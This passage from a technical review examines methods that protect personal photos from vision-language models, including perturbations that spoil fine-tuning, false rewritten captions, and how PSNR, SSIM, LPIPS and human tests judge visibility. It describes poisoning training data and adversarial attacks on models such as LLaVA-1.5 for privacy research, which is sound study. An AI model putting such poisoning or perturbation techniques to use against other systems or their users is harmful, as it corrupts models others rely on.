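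The owner can't change the text here, because the attacker writes it. *DP²-VL* also doesn't use min-min optimization. It computes each photo's vectors after LLaVA-1.5's projector and pushes them towards the opposite of their original direction, using 1,000 rounds at 8/255. During fine-tuning, the model links the person's name to this displaced region. A clean photo of the same person produces vectors outside that region, so the model doesn't give the name.

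The attacker fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the model then identified the person in new, clean photos. Brief prompts ask for a description, while detailed prompts ask about the person directly:

| Share of training photos protected | Brief prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
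| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

Protecting every photo worked very well, but more than half of the drop in identification came from protecting the last fifth of them. If a model were trained on 25 photos of a person, five unprotected ones would be enough for it to identify that person about half the time or more. Most people have more than five old photos online, and friends post others.

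The attacker in this scenario also adds synthetic images of the target. Miao and colleagues appear to have protected these along with the rest of the training set, although a real attacker would create them after the owner had posted the photos. The 100% row may therefore represent more control over the training data than any owner has.

The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, which identified the person 3.1% and 5.2% of the time when given brief prompts. Qwen-VL correctly linked the person to their belongings in 8.2% of cases with brief prompts and 19.3% with detailed ones. But Miao and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each model, so these results don't show that a perturbation made for one model works against another. An image owner who guesses the wrong model may get much less protection.

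### Changing only the text

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, rewrite the captions and leave the images unchanged. In the stronger version of their method, a language model replaces the person's name with someone else's, so that a photo of Donald Trump gets a caption about Joe Biden.

They added such pairs to a general set of captioned images and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the combined set. With 20, 50 or 100 altered pairs, the model never identified Trump in 200 test photos. With the same numbers of pairs protected by three earlier methods, including error-minimising noise and multi-step error minimisation, it identified him 83% to 98.5% of the time, compared with about 97% after training on unprotected pairs. In a second test, the rewritten captions cut identification to 0% for 10 of 11 pairs of celebrities.

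Adding image noise to the false captions usually weakened the protection. With 100 pairs, it raised the identification rate from 0% to 81.5%. It helped only with five pairs, lowering the rate from 27% to 18%.

Despite these results, image protection can work on LLaVA-1.5. *DP²-VL* cut identification to 2.1% on the same model, but its perturbation was designed for the model's own encoder and projector and covered every photo. Writing false captions requires neither gradients nor a guess about the encoder.

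It isn't surprising that captions with the wrong name work, since a model trained to call Trump "Biden" has learned a false label. Such captions are false for human readers too, although Yi and colleagues say that their method introduces no factual misinformation. They could also link the owner's private life to someone who never agreed to it. A milder version of the method names both people, but it gives little protection. The model still identified Trump 91% to 94.5% of the time with 20 or more pairs.

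Whether it is better to protect the image or the caption depends on who writes the training text. If a company scrapes photos together with their captions, the caption is easier to change, and an owner can leave the name out instead of inventing one. An attacker who already knows the name, as in *DP²-VL*, will add it to the training text regardless of the original caption, so the owner can only change the image, and has to do so in almost every photo.

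## How visibility is measured

A protected photo should look the same to people as the original. To check this, most researchers compare the two versions with a formula, usually PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, because a computer can easily apply it to thousands of photos. None of these formulas directly measures whether a person would notice the change. Some researchers also ask people to look at the photos.

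### PSNR and the lowest value a budget allows

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change over all $N$ colour values. With $x_i$ for an original value and $x'_i$ for the published one, both on the 0–255 scale,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}$$

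The square root of the mean squared error (MSE) is the typical size of the change, in colour steps. Halving that change raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by about 6 decibels (dB), and two identical images have an infinite PSNR.

A per-pixel budget sets a floor under the PSNR. If no value can change by more than $\epsilon$ colour steps, the MSE can't exceed $\epsilon^2$, so

$$\text{PSNR} \ge 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\epsilon}$$

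The table compares this floor with the values that Fan and colleagues measured for their selective refusals on BLIP-2. The last column converts the measured PSNR back into colour steps.

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Measured PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 37.6 dB | 3.4 steps |
| 6/255 | 32.6 dB | 35.1 dB | 4.5 steps |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 33.0 dB | 5.7 steps |
| 10/255 | 28.1 dB | 31.4 dB | 6.8 steps |
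| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | n/a | n/a |
| 26/255 | 19.8 dB | n/a | n/a |

The measured values are higher than the floor because many colour values change by less than the limit. The typical change is 84% of the limit at 4/255 but 68% at 10/255. The search runs long enough to reach the limit everywhere, since it moves each value by half a colour step per round for at least 80 rounds, and a value whose gradient never changed sign would reach a limit of 10 steps after 20 rounds. Many gradients evidently change sign, which moves the value back towards where it started. Values close to black or white also have less room to move in one direction.

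For perturbations limited by a per-pixel budget, PSNR adds little information beyond the budget itself. At 8/255, a pattern that uses the full budget at every pixel scores 30.1 dB, and random noise spread evenly across the allowed range scores 34.8 dB. Most computed perturbations will score between these two values, whether or not they are visible.

PSNR also ignores where the changes are. Suppose the owner rewrites the terrace menu, which covers 1% of the photo, and this changes the colour values there by 80 steps. The MSE is 0.01 × 80² = 64, the same as for a faint pattern of 8 steps across the whole picture. The photo with the new menu and the one with a slightly grainy sky both score 30.1 dB.

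### SSIM and the difference between sky and tiles

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (*Image Quality Assessment*, 2004) showed that images with the same mean squared error (MSE) can look very different. They altered a photo of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The versions with shifted brightness or stretched contrast still looked good, while the blurred and heavily compressed ones looked much worse.

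Their alternative, structural similarity (SSIM), compares a small window of one image with the same window of the other:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance (how much the brightness varies), and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance (how much the two windows vary together). The constants $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 = 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 = 58.5$ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The window is 11 × 11 pixels, weighted towards its centre, and slides across the photo one pixel at a time. The final score is the average over all positions. The boat photo scored 0.99 with shifted brightness and 0.92 with stretched contrast, compared with 0.71 when blurred and 0.69 when compressed.

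Suppose noise moves every pixel up or down by 8 steps at random, which gives it a variance of 64. Assume that it leaves the average brightness of a patch unchanged and is independent of the texture. The brightness terms then cancel, and for a patch with an original variance of $\sigma^2$ the formula becomes

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2 + 58.5}{2\sigma^2 + 64 + 58.5}$$

Equally strong noise gives a patch of flat sky and a patch of roof tiles the same PSNR, 30.1 dB, but different SSIM scores. The sky has a variance of 0 and scores 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. The roof tiles have a variance of 1,000 and score 2058.5/2122.5, or about 0.97. SSIM therefore reflects contrast masking, in which strong texture makes a faint pattern harder to see.

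Papers usually report only the average SSIM over the whole photo. Fan and colleagues report 0.92 at a budget of 6/255 for all three models. If their typical change of 4.5 steps acted like random noise, flat sky would score 0.74 and the tiles 0.99. A photo that was 27% sky and the rest tiles would then average 0.92. A high average can therefore hide a much lower score in the areas where people are most likely to see the noise.

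SSIM and PSNR can rank methods differently, as they do for the two methods Fan and colleagues used for comparison. Masking the private parts of a photo gave a PSNR of 20.3 dB and an SSIM of 0.875, while an image encryption method gave 27.8 dB and 0.748. The encrypted photos are therefore closer to the originals than the masked ones by PSNR, but further from them by SSIM. This is probably because masking leaves most SSIM windows untouched. A black box over an eighth of a photo would be obvious to anyone, yet the SSIM would be close to 0 inside the box and 1 almost everywhere else, for an average of about 0.875.

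The SSIM score also depends on the software. In their tests, Wang, Bovik and colleagues used only the brightness of each image and averaged blocks of 2 × 2 pixels before calculating SSIM. In the example, this averaging cuts the variance of the random noise from 64 to 16 and raises the score of the flat sky from 0.48 to 0.79. Published SSIM scores are hard to compare unless the papers describe these steps.

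An optimiser can also raise SSIM without reducing the error. Wang, Bovik and colleagues started from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30 and searched for the highest and lowest SSIM they could reach while keeping the MSE at 2,500. They reached 0.93 and −0.54. The typical error was 50 colour steps in both cases, so a high SSIM doesn't guarantee that the colour values are close to the original. If a protection method includes SSIM in its loss, its SSIM score is weak evidence that the result looks right.

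### LPIPS and what a network makes of the change

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The calculation has four steps:

1. The program runs both images through a network trained to classify photos, such as AlexNet or VGG.
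2. In several layers, it takes the vector of feature values at each position and scales it to length 1.
3. It subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each feature's difference by a learned weight, then squares the results and adds them up.
4. It averages over all positions in a layer and adds up the layers.

With $\hat y_{l,p}$ for the scaled vector at position $p$ in layer $l$, $P_l$ for the number of positions and $c_l$ for the weights, the distance is

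$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{P_l}\sum_p \left\lVert c_l \odot (\hat y_{l,p} - \hat y'_{l,p}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. Suppose a position has only two features, with vectors (1, 0) in the original and (0.8, 0.6) in the altered photo, and weights of 1 and 0.5. The weighted differences are 0.2 and −0.3, so this position contributes 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Identical images score 0.

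The weights come from human judgments. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Across six test sets, the features of three classifiers agreed with people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, even before Zhang, Isola and colleagues tuned the weights. SSIM and squared pixel error agreed about 63% of the time, and human agreement was 74%.

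LPIPS was tested against people's judgments of which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, so it provides no threshold below which a change becomes invisible. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that LPIPS is very good at comparing patches but predicts people's average quality ratings less well, especially for types of distortion not in its training data. Perturbations computed against a vision encoder may well be one such type.

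LPIPS may overstate how visible these perturbations are. They are designed to move a network's features as far as possible with small pixel changes, and some of that effect may carry over to AlexNet or VGG, whose features LPIPS compares. The LPIPS distance would then rise even if people saw no difference.

LPIPS values from different networks are not on the same scale, because the networks have different layers, features and learned weights. A value such as 0.07 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network was used. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a method for detecting generated images, mainly uses five layers of VGG16, and *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) also uses a VGG version. Other papers use AlexNet.

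Image size affects LPIPS because each feature responds to an area of fixed pixel size. A roof tile that fills this area in a small photo may extend far beyond it in a large one. Shrinking a photo before the comparison also averages out fine noise. Reducing a 4000 × 3000 photo to 224 × 224 combines about 240 pixels into each new one, which would weaken random noise of 8 steps to about half a step. LPIPS would then be close to zero, although someone who opened the full-size photo might see the grain. *VeilLens* avoids this by comparing its street photos at their original 2048 × 1024 pixels.

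Known, harmless changes can help make sense of the values. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, computed perturbations that change how confident a model appears without changing its answer. The purpose isn't privacy, but they used the usual signed-gradient loop at 8/255, on four open models. They measured LPIPS with AlexNet and compared the results with two everyday image operations:

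| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Perturbation at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

By LPIPS, the perturbed image is about eleven times as far from the original as the JPEG file but slightly closer than the cropped photo. The perturbation may still be easier to see than the two-pixel crop. Cropping shifts edges so slightly that hardly anyone would notice, but both formulas compare the same position in the two images and count every shifted edge as a difference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for geometric changes.

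Some images scored much worse than the averages. LPIPS reached 0.385 in the most affected image, and the lowest SSIM was 0.666. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a minority of the perturbations are visible on close inspection, and don't claim invisibility.

### Scores that don't compare a photo with its original

Some scores, such as Fréchet inception distance (FID), don't compare a protected photo directly with its original. FID compares the statistics of neural network features in two sets of images, so it can't show whether any particular photo has changed noticeably.

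No-reference scores measure a photo's quality without comparing it to the original. CLIPIQA uses CLIP to estimate how natural and well made the photo looks. NIQE measures how far the photo's local statistics differ from those of ordinary, undistorted photos. MUSIQ is a network trained to predict people's quality ratings from several sizes of the same image. *VeilLens* reports MUSIQ alongside PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

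These scores are useful for redrawn or edited photos, where a pixel-by-pixel comparison can be misleading. But they only measure whether the result looks like a good photo, so a neatly repainted sign with the wrong town name could score as well as the real one. CLIPIQA may also underrate the quality of images protected by methods such as GeoShield and M-Attack. These methods compute their perturbations against CLIP encoders, so they could lower the score by disturbing CLIP's features, even where a person would see no loss of quality.

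### What the ratings of a diffusion method mean

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SSIM, used automatic scores and human raters to evaluate their diffusion method, which alters a photo to suggest a false location. Compared with GeoShield, M-Attack and ReasonBreak, it had the best CLIPIQA score and improved PSNR by up to 54.85% and FID by up to 74.08%. They give the absolute values only in charts.

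A percentage gain in PSNR is hard to interpret because decibels are logarithmic. Going from 30 to 33 dB is a gain of only 10%, but it halves the squared error. The largest gain, 54.85%, is also puzzling. GeoShield and M-Attack ran at 8/255, so neither could fall below 30.1 dB if the image size stayed the same. A 54.85% gain over either one would mean at least 46.6 dB, or a typical error of at most 1.2 colour steps. A method that redraws the whole photo is unlikely to be that close to the original. Resizing before the comparison could explain the gain, because it can push a baseline below 30.1 dB. A comparison with ReasonBreak could also explain it, if ReasonBreak ran at its usual 16/255.

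On some datasets, the diffusion method's LPIPS was slightly worse than an earlier method's. Wang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is especially sensitive to the high-level features their method changes. That is possible, but LPIPS would also rise if the method slightly redrew details, which people might see.

The human evaluation had two tasks. In one, raters scored how natural a protected photo looked. In the other, they scored how similar it was to the original. The five levels, in shortened form, were:

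| Score | Naturalness | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Change almost imperceptible in normal viewing | Hard to tell apart without comparing pixels |
| 4 | Very faint change, found only by careful inspection or comparison | Same content, with minor differences in texture or colour |
| 3 | Noise or rough edges noticeable without zooming in | Noticeable changes in some areas |
| 2 | Clearly visible noise or colour shifts | Several areas clearly different |
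| 1 | Severe noise or distortion | Substantially different appearance |

The diffusion method averaged a rating of more than 4.85 on both tasks, well ahead of the other three methods. The ratings support its lead in PSNR, FID and CLIPIQA, and suggest that its slightly worse LPIPS didn't matter much to these raters.

The averages come from only three volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced which photo. Wang and colleagues chose them for their expertise in reasoning models rather than in image quality. The photos showed private places with people in them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many photos each person rated. In their 2004 study, Wang, Bovik and colleagues collected ratings from 13 to 25 people for each compressed image and adjusted for some people giving higher scores than others.

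Some raters may have seen a change even when the average is above 4.85, because nearly 15% of the ratings could have been 4s if the rest were 5s. A 4 for naturalness allows noise in smooth areas that a rater can find by looking carefully. Even a 5 only requires that nothing stands out in normal viewing, so a close comparison might still reveal the change.

The wording of the naturalness scale may have favoured the diffusion method. Its descriptions mostly cover noise, rough texture and colour shifts, which are typical of perturbations with a per-pixel limit. A diffusion model is more likely to garble small lettering, which the scale doesn't cover. Wang, Bovik and colleagues note that people give the same image different quality scores when the instructions change.

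### Rating a photo and spotting the altered one

A rating measures how much a change bothers people or how strongly it stands out, not whether they can detect it. The boat image with stretched contrast, for example, looked very good, although anyone could see that it differed from the original.

A detection test puts the question directly. In one version, people see the original and the protected photo in random order and have to pick the altered one. If they can't see any difference, they will be right half the time. If they see the difference in a share $s$ of the trials and guess in the rest, the share of correct answers is

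$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

So 75% correct answers would mean that people saw the change in half of the trials.

Naturalness ratings and detection tests can give very different results for the same photo. Suppose a protected photo of a terrace has a little grain in the sky. Someone who sees it on its own may give it the top naturalness rating of 5, because phone photos often have some grain. If the same person sees both the original and the protected version and has to find the altered one, they could learn to check the sky and be right every time, a detection rate of 100%.

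A detection test has correct answers, so researchers can tell whether people are paying attention or just guessing. Zhang, Isola and colleagues ran one alongside their similarity judgments. People saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Each person judged 160 test pairs and 40 control pairs. Of the controls, 32 were identical and 8 differed by heavy noise.

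People answered "same" for 27.9% of the test pairs and 70.4% of the control pairs. Since 80% of the control pairs were identical, people called at least 12% of those different. A study that showed only protected photos would count such false alarms as detections.

Even a careful detection test needs many trials before a result near 50% is good evidence that people can't see the change. With 100 independent trials, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so people might still have seen the change in up to a fifth of the trials. With 400 trials, the margin is about 5 points, so that upper limit falls to a tenth.

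How people view the photos matters too. Someone who misses a difference between two small patches in one second might find it easily on a large screen with time to zoom in. A test used to support a claim that a change is imperceptible should therefore let people compare the protected photo with the original for as long as they like. Friends scrolling past the terrace photo never see the original, so a test of whether they would notice anything only needs to mix protected and untouched photos on a phone screen and ask people which ones look altered.

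## Where claims of imperceptibility are weak

A small per-pixel budget doesn't prove that people won't notice a perturbation. Visibility also depends on how many pixel values change, where in the picture the changes are, and how large the picture is on the screen.

### The same budget can look very different

*VeilLens* tests two earlier location-hiding methods on 100 street photos, both with a budget of 8/255. GeoShield changes the whole photo, while MM-PGD changes only the areas that matter most to two scene classifiers. LPIPS was 7.7 times as high with GeoShield as with MM-PGD. The MUSIQ score, which predicts people's quality ratings, fell from 37.9 to 30.9 with GeoShield but only to 37.8 with MM-PGD.

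The average PSNR was 34.2 dB for GeoShield and 45.5 dB for MM-PGD, which corresponds to typical changes of about 5.0 and 1.4 colour steps. Most of this gap must come from larger changes to each pixel. The developers attribute it to the number of pixels changed, which was 99.3% for GeoShield and 61.3% for MM-PGD, but that would make GeoShield's squared error only 1.6 times as large, and it was about 14 times as large. GeoShield's search ran for 100 rounds and MM-PGD's for 20, so it had more time to push values to the limit.

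GeoShield's changes are far more visible than MM-PGD's, and it also protected better, though not always by much. In the main test on 500 photos, Gemini 3 Flash located 41.6% of the originals within 0.5 km, 29.2% of the MM-PGD versions and 27.2% of the GeoShield versions. GPT-5.2 located 11.4%, 8.8% and 6.4%, respectively.

These numbers come from a paper on a competing method, which tested GeoShield on square tiles 1,024 pixels wide instead of the 640 × 640 images that GeoShield's designers used. One table in the paper also lists MM-PGD's budget as 0.5, although the largest change measured in its photos, about 9 colour steps, fits a budget of 8/255 much better. LPIPS may also exaggerate the visibility of a perturbation that targets neural features. But the two people who rated photos for Wu and colleagues also gave GeoShield lower ratings.

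Budgets are no better a guide across studies. This table adds the measurements of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues for VIP, which hides one area of a picture, and those of Khanmohammadi and colleagues for their attack on a model's confidence. The rows run from the lowest LPIPS to the highest:

| Perturbation | Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PGD | 8/255 | 0.035 | 0.989 |
| VIP on BLIP-2 | 20/255 | 0.039 | 0.938 |
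| Confidence attack on four VLMs | 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| VIP on BLIP-2 | none | 0.097 | 0.893 |
| VIP on BLIP-2 | 51/255 | 0.175 | 0.804 |
| GeoShield | 8/255 | 0.273 | 0.852 |

The studies used different photos and image sizes, and perhaps different versions of LPIPS, so small differences between their scores are not very informative. The three VIP rows are easier to compare because they come from the same experiment. VIP's pictures stayed closer to the originals with no limit on the perturbation than with a limit of 51/255. The difference was even larger on InstructBLIP, where LPIPS was 0.127 without the limit and 0.387 with it.

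Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that different parts of a picture tolerate different amounts of change, so a single high limit can lead the search to a poor solution. Another possible reason is that their program stops once the model no longer detects the object, and a run without a limit may reach that point with a few large changes and many small ones.

The goal of the search also affects how visible the result is. When VIP targeted only the first layer of BLIP-2's encoder, without a limit, the average SSIM was 0.488 and the model detected 26.0% of the hidden objects. When it targeted the first 24 layers, the change was less visible and protected better, with SSIM rising to 0.893 and detection falling to 6.1%.

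### PrivMark's large budget

PrivMark, which steers a model away from personal traits, uses a budget of 26/255, more than three times ImageProtector's. Xing and colleagues call the result "visually subtle", but they report no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Their evidence is one example photo, shown at several budgets.

As a rough guide to what such a budget allows, random noise that fills the whole 26-step range would give an image a PSNR of about 24.6 dB. By the same calculation as before, the SSIM would be about 0.21 for a patch of flat sky and about 0.90 for a patch of roof tiles. PrivMark's actual changes could be weaker or stronger than this noise.

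The published numbers allow an estimate for the search's starting pattern, which has a total length (L2 norm) of 6.26 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Spread over a 224 × 224 image, that is a typical change of about 4 colour steps out of 255. The search then runs for 100 rounds, which could move a value by more than 100 steps in total, so many values may end up at the limit of 26.

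Two results indirectly suggest visible damage. A face detector missed about a third of the faces in the protected photos, and LLaVA-1.5 described one protected photo as "colorful, pixelated". But a perturbation designed to disturb a model can make it describe the picture wrongly, and LLaVA-1.5 also called one of the unprotected photos slightly blurry.

PrivMark's refusals level off at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, but Xing and colleagues chose 26/255 as the smallest value that comfortably covers both refusals and descriptions. Because they computed a separate perturbation for each, they could have kept the refusal version at 8/255. Its largest possible squared error would then have been less than a tenth of what it is at 26/255.

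### Noise in the sky

Perturbations show first in the smooth areas of a picture. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) includes a method that changes pictures slightly so that a search system can recognise edited copies. Even with a per-pixel limit of 4/255, the changes were visible in flat areas such as the sea or the sky. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also noticed that VIP's changes were easier to see in flat areas than in textured ones.

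A change of 4 brightness steps can be enough to see in a smooth area like the sky. Suppose the sky above the terrace has a brightness value of 200, and the perturbation raises one pixel to 204 and lowers its neighbour to 196. On a typical screen, the first pixel then gives off about 9% more light than the second. The eye blends neighbouring pixels from far enough away, but the difference may show when someone zooms in. The same change is much harder to find on the church roof, where neighbouring tiles already differ by dozens of steps.

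The thesis avoids the problem by giving each pixel its own allowance. One part, $B$, depends on the brightness of the background, and the other, $C$, on how much contrast there is nearby. The combined allowance is

$$H = B + C - 0.3\min(B, C)$$

A patch of sky with $B = 4$ and $C = 0$ has an allowance of 4, while a patch of roof tiles with $B = 4$ and $C = 12$ has an allowance of 14.8. The method also lets blue values change about five times as much as green ones, because blue contributes less to perceived brightness.

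Across 10,000 pictures, the largest change in each picture averaged 14.5 colour steps, more than three times the limit of 4. Even so, the thesis describes the changes as very hard to notice. In a side-by-side example of the same picture with both kinds of perturbation, the one with the larger maximum change is much less visible.

PSNR doesn't predict visibility either. In one thesis's examples, noise limited to 4/255 was visible in the sky, even though that limit guarantees a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB. When the limit varied with the texture of the image, the changes were hard to notice even in pictures below 35 dB. These judgments come from the thesis itself, but they fit what is known about contrast masking. A protective perturbation could also use a texture-based limit instead of one limit for the whole photo, although this would allow less change in photos that are mostly sky.

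### Example pictures and small test images

Example pictures can show flaws that a score doesn't capture, such as traces of a different picture. *VEAttack* (2025) compares its attack on vision encoders with AnyAttack and FOA-Attack, which pull a photo's features towards those of a target photo. In one example, both left recognisable outlines of fruit on a green leaf. If the owner of the terrace photo uses a photo of a street in Osaka as the target, faint shapes from that street could appear in the sky, where they would look stranger than ordinary grain.

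In the same paper, M-Attack leaves obvious distortions in the texture of a picture. But VEAttack used a much smaller perturbation than the methods it was compared with, so it may look better in these pictures mostly because it changed them less. A fair test would give all the methods the same perturbation budget.

Example images can also mislead because someone has to choose them. A photo of a crowded market hides noise better than a portrait against a white wall, so one good example shows that a perturbation can be hard to see, but not how often it is.

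A perturbation that is hard to see on a small test image may also be easier to see on a large photo. If an owner enlarged one of ImageProtector's 224 × 224 patterns to fit a 4000 × 3000 phone photo, each value would cover a block of about 18 × 13 pixels. Fine grain would turn into blotches, which are harder for the eye to blend. A PSNR measured on the small image wouldn't reveal this, because enlarging the pattern leaves the typical change to each pixel about the same.

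Computing the perturbation for the full-size photo avoids the blocks but can leave other traces. The system in the watermarking thesis shrinks each picture to 288 × 288 pixels before analysing it, and this gave the perturbation a regular pattern. Such a pattern may be easier to spot in a flat area than random grain of the same strength.

### Averages and misleading scores

An owner who posts one photo needs to know how that photo will look, and an average over a thousand others may not help much. In the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the worst photo in each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset had an LPIPS of at least 0.226, more than three times the overall mean.

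The researchers declined to call the changes invisible, even though the mean SSIM was 0.892 and they had checked the pixel limit on all 120,000 saved files.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, by contrast, call SSIM scores above 0.85 excellent and scores above 0.75 acceptable. The GeoShield photos in the *VeilLens* comparison would count as excellent by that standard, with an SSIM of 0.852, even though GeoShield had the highest LPIPS of all the methods tested. Such cut-offs need support from people's judgments of similar changes.

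An obvious edit can also score well. In the same comparison, blurring any text in the photo gave an SSIM of 0.997 and an LPIPS of 0.006, better than every other method. The blur changed only 0.5% of the pixels, but anyone who tried to read the text would notice it.

Scores can also err the other way, by penalising changes that people barely see. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way to protect photos from AI video generators, partly by changing their colour. The method had the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB) of six methods. The paper argues that these scores exaggerate subtle colour changes that people are less likely to notice.

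That is plausible. Raising a pixel's green value by 8 steps increases its perceived brightness by about 4.7 steps, while raising its blue value by 8 adds only 0.9, yet the squared error is the same. People are also generally less sensitive to fine variations in colour than in brightness. But the paper compares methods using only SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, and even on LPIPS its method came only third. If these scores are unreliable for colour changes, the paper needs results from human viewers to show that its changes are harder to see.

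### What people notice, and what influences them

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether small perturbations affect people's judgments. They computed the perturbations against image classifiers, not vision-language models, but their budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, cover most of those used for protection.

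People saw two altered versions of the same photo side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, the photo might show an omelette, with one version altered to make classifiers label it a cat and the other to make them label it a truck. Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others. Since the same two versions appeared with both questions, people couldn't score well by always choosing the noisier one.

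At a budget of 2/255, people made the choice that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on the 389 participants was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget.

The experiment rules out the strongest version of the claim of imperceptibility, that a change of a few colour steps has no effect at all on human vision. It doesn't show that people noticed the change, because someone may lean slightly towards one picture without being able to say what is different about it. People may also see noise clearly without being influenced by it.

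In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared two versions of a photo with the same perturbation, except that in one version they mirrored it from left to right before adding it. Both patterns had the same largest change and the same average error, but in a control test, the version with the unmirrored pattern looked more distorted. The visibility of a pattern therefore depends partly on how it lines up with the contents of the photo.

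An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found weaker evidence of similarity between people and networks. Their agreement on adversarial images was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell to near chance after controls for factors such as the choice of images and the possible answers. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

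The two findings are compatible. A shift from 50% to 52% is close to chance, and detecting it takes a large experiment. An owner has little reason to worry about an influence of that size on friends who see the terrace photo. It matters more in practice whether those friends would notice something wrong with the picture, and neither finding directly shows whether they would.

### Whether a photo only needs to look acceptable

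A defender of these methods can reply that friends see a holiday photo for a few seconds on a phone, without comparing it with the original, so it only has to look good enough to share. *VeilLens* uses this kind of standard. It aims for protected photos that are suitable for normal sharing and have few visible flaws, but doesn't require the changes to be invisible.

Their study of 25 people fits that aim. Participants saw the original, the protected version and an overlay marking the edited areas, so they knew where to look, and still rated the acceptability of the edits 5.69 out of 7 on average. They had also just read what a model could infer from the original, which may have made them more willing to accept flaws. The result supports the claim that people will accept such edits when they understand the reason for them.

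Platforms also help the defender by shrinking photos for display. When a phone shows a photo 4,000 pixels wide in a space 1,080 pixels wide, each pixel on the screen combines about 14 pixels of the photo, which reduces random grain of 8 colour steps to about 2. Coarser patterns don't average out like this, so an enlarged perturbation would remain visible.

A photo's owner also has less reason to hide the change than an attacker. A little grain in the sky doesn't matter if the friends in the photo like the picture. *VeilLens* even suggests adding film grain as a protective effect, because people already know it as a style.

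This is a good reason to use a slightly visible perturbation, but not to call it imperceptible. The difference matters to a photographer who sells large prints, or to a platform that wants to protect every upload by default. A stranger who recognises the pattern also knows that the photo is protected, and can try to remove the perturbation or use another model.

### A test that could support the stronger word

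Researchers who claim that a perturbation is imperceptible should check the saved files that an owner would publish, at full size. They should choose the test photos before seeing any results, and include clear skies, plain walls and skin as well as busy streets. They should then test protection by giving the same files to the vision-language model. Otherwise, a paper could report invisibility at one perturbation budget and strong protection at another.

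Participants would then see the original, labelled as such, next to two unlabelled copies. They would have to pick the perturbed one, with no time limit and the option to zoom in.

Two more comparisons would help interpret the result. Photos with random noise of the same average strength would show how visible any change of that size is. Photos with a mirrored version of the computed pattern, as in the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, would show whether the original pattern is easier to see because it aligns with the picture.

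The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the researcher wants to show that people see the change in at most 5% of trials, which corresponds to at most 52.5% correct answers. If 40 people judge 40 photos each, they give 1,600 answers, and a result of exactly 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same person or about the same photo are not independent.

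The overall result could still hide a few photos with visible changes. If everyone spotted the change in two of the 40 photos and guessed on the rest, the average would be only 52.5%. The researcher should therefore also report how many people were right about each photo. If all 40 people guessed, about 20 would pick the altered copy of a photo. If 30 or more pick it, the change in that photo is almost certainly visible.

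The test that doesn't show viewers the originals is enough to support the weaker claim that a photo looks normal in a feed. If people marked protected photos as altered no more often than untouched ones, the owner could reasonably expect friends not to notice.

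## What removes the protection

The terrace photo may lose its protection before any model reads it, because platforms compress and shrink uploads to save space. A stranger who suspects the photo is protected can also process the downloaded copy to remove the protection. Both may use the same operations, but the stranger can degrade the photo more, since it only has to stay readable to the model, while a platform has to keep it attractive to users.

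### Why fine patterns are fragile

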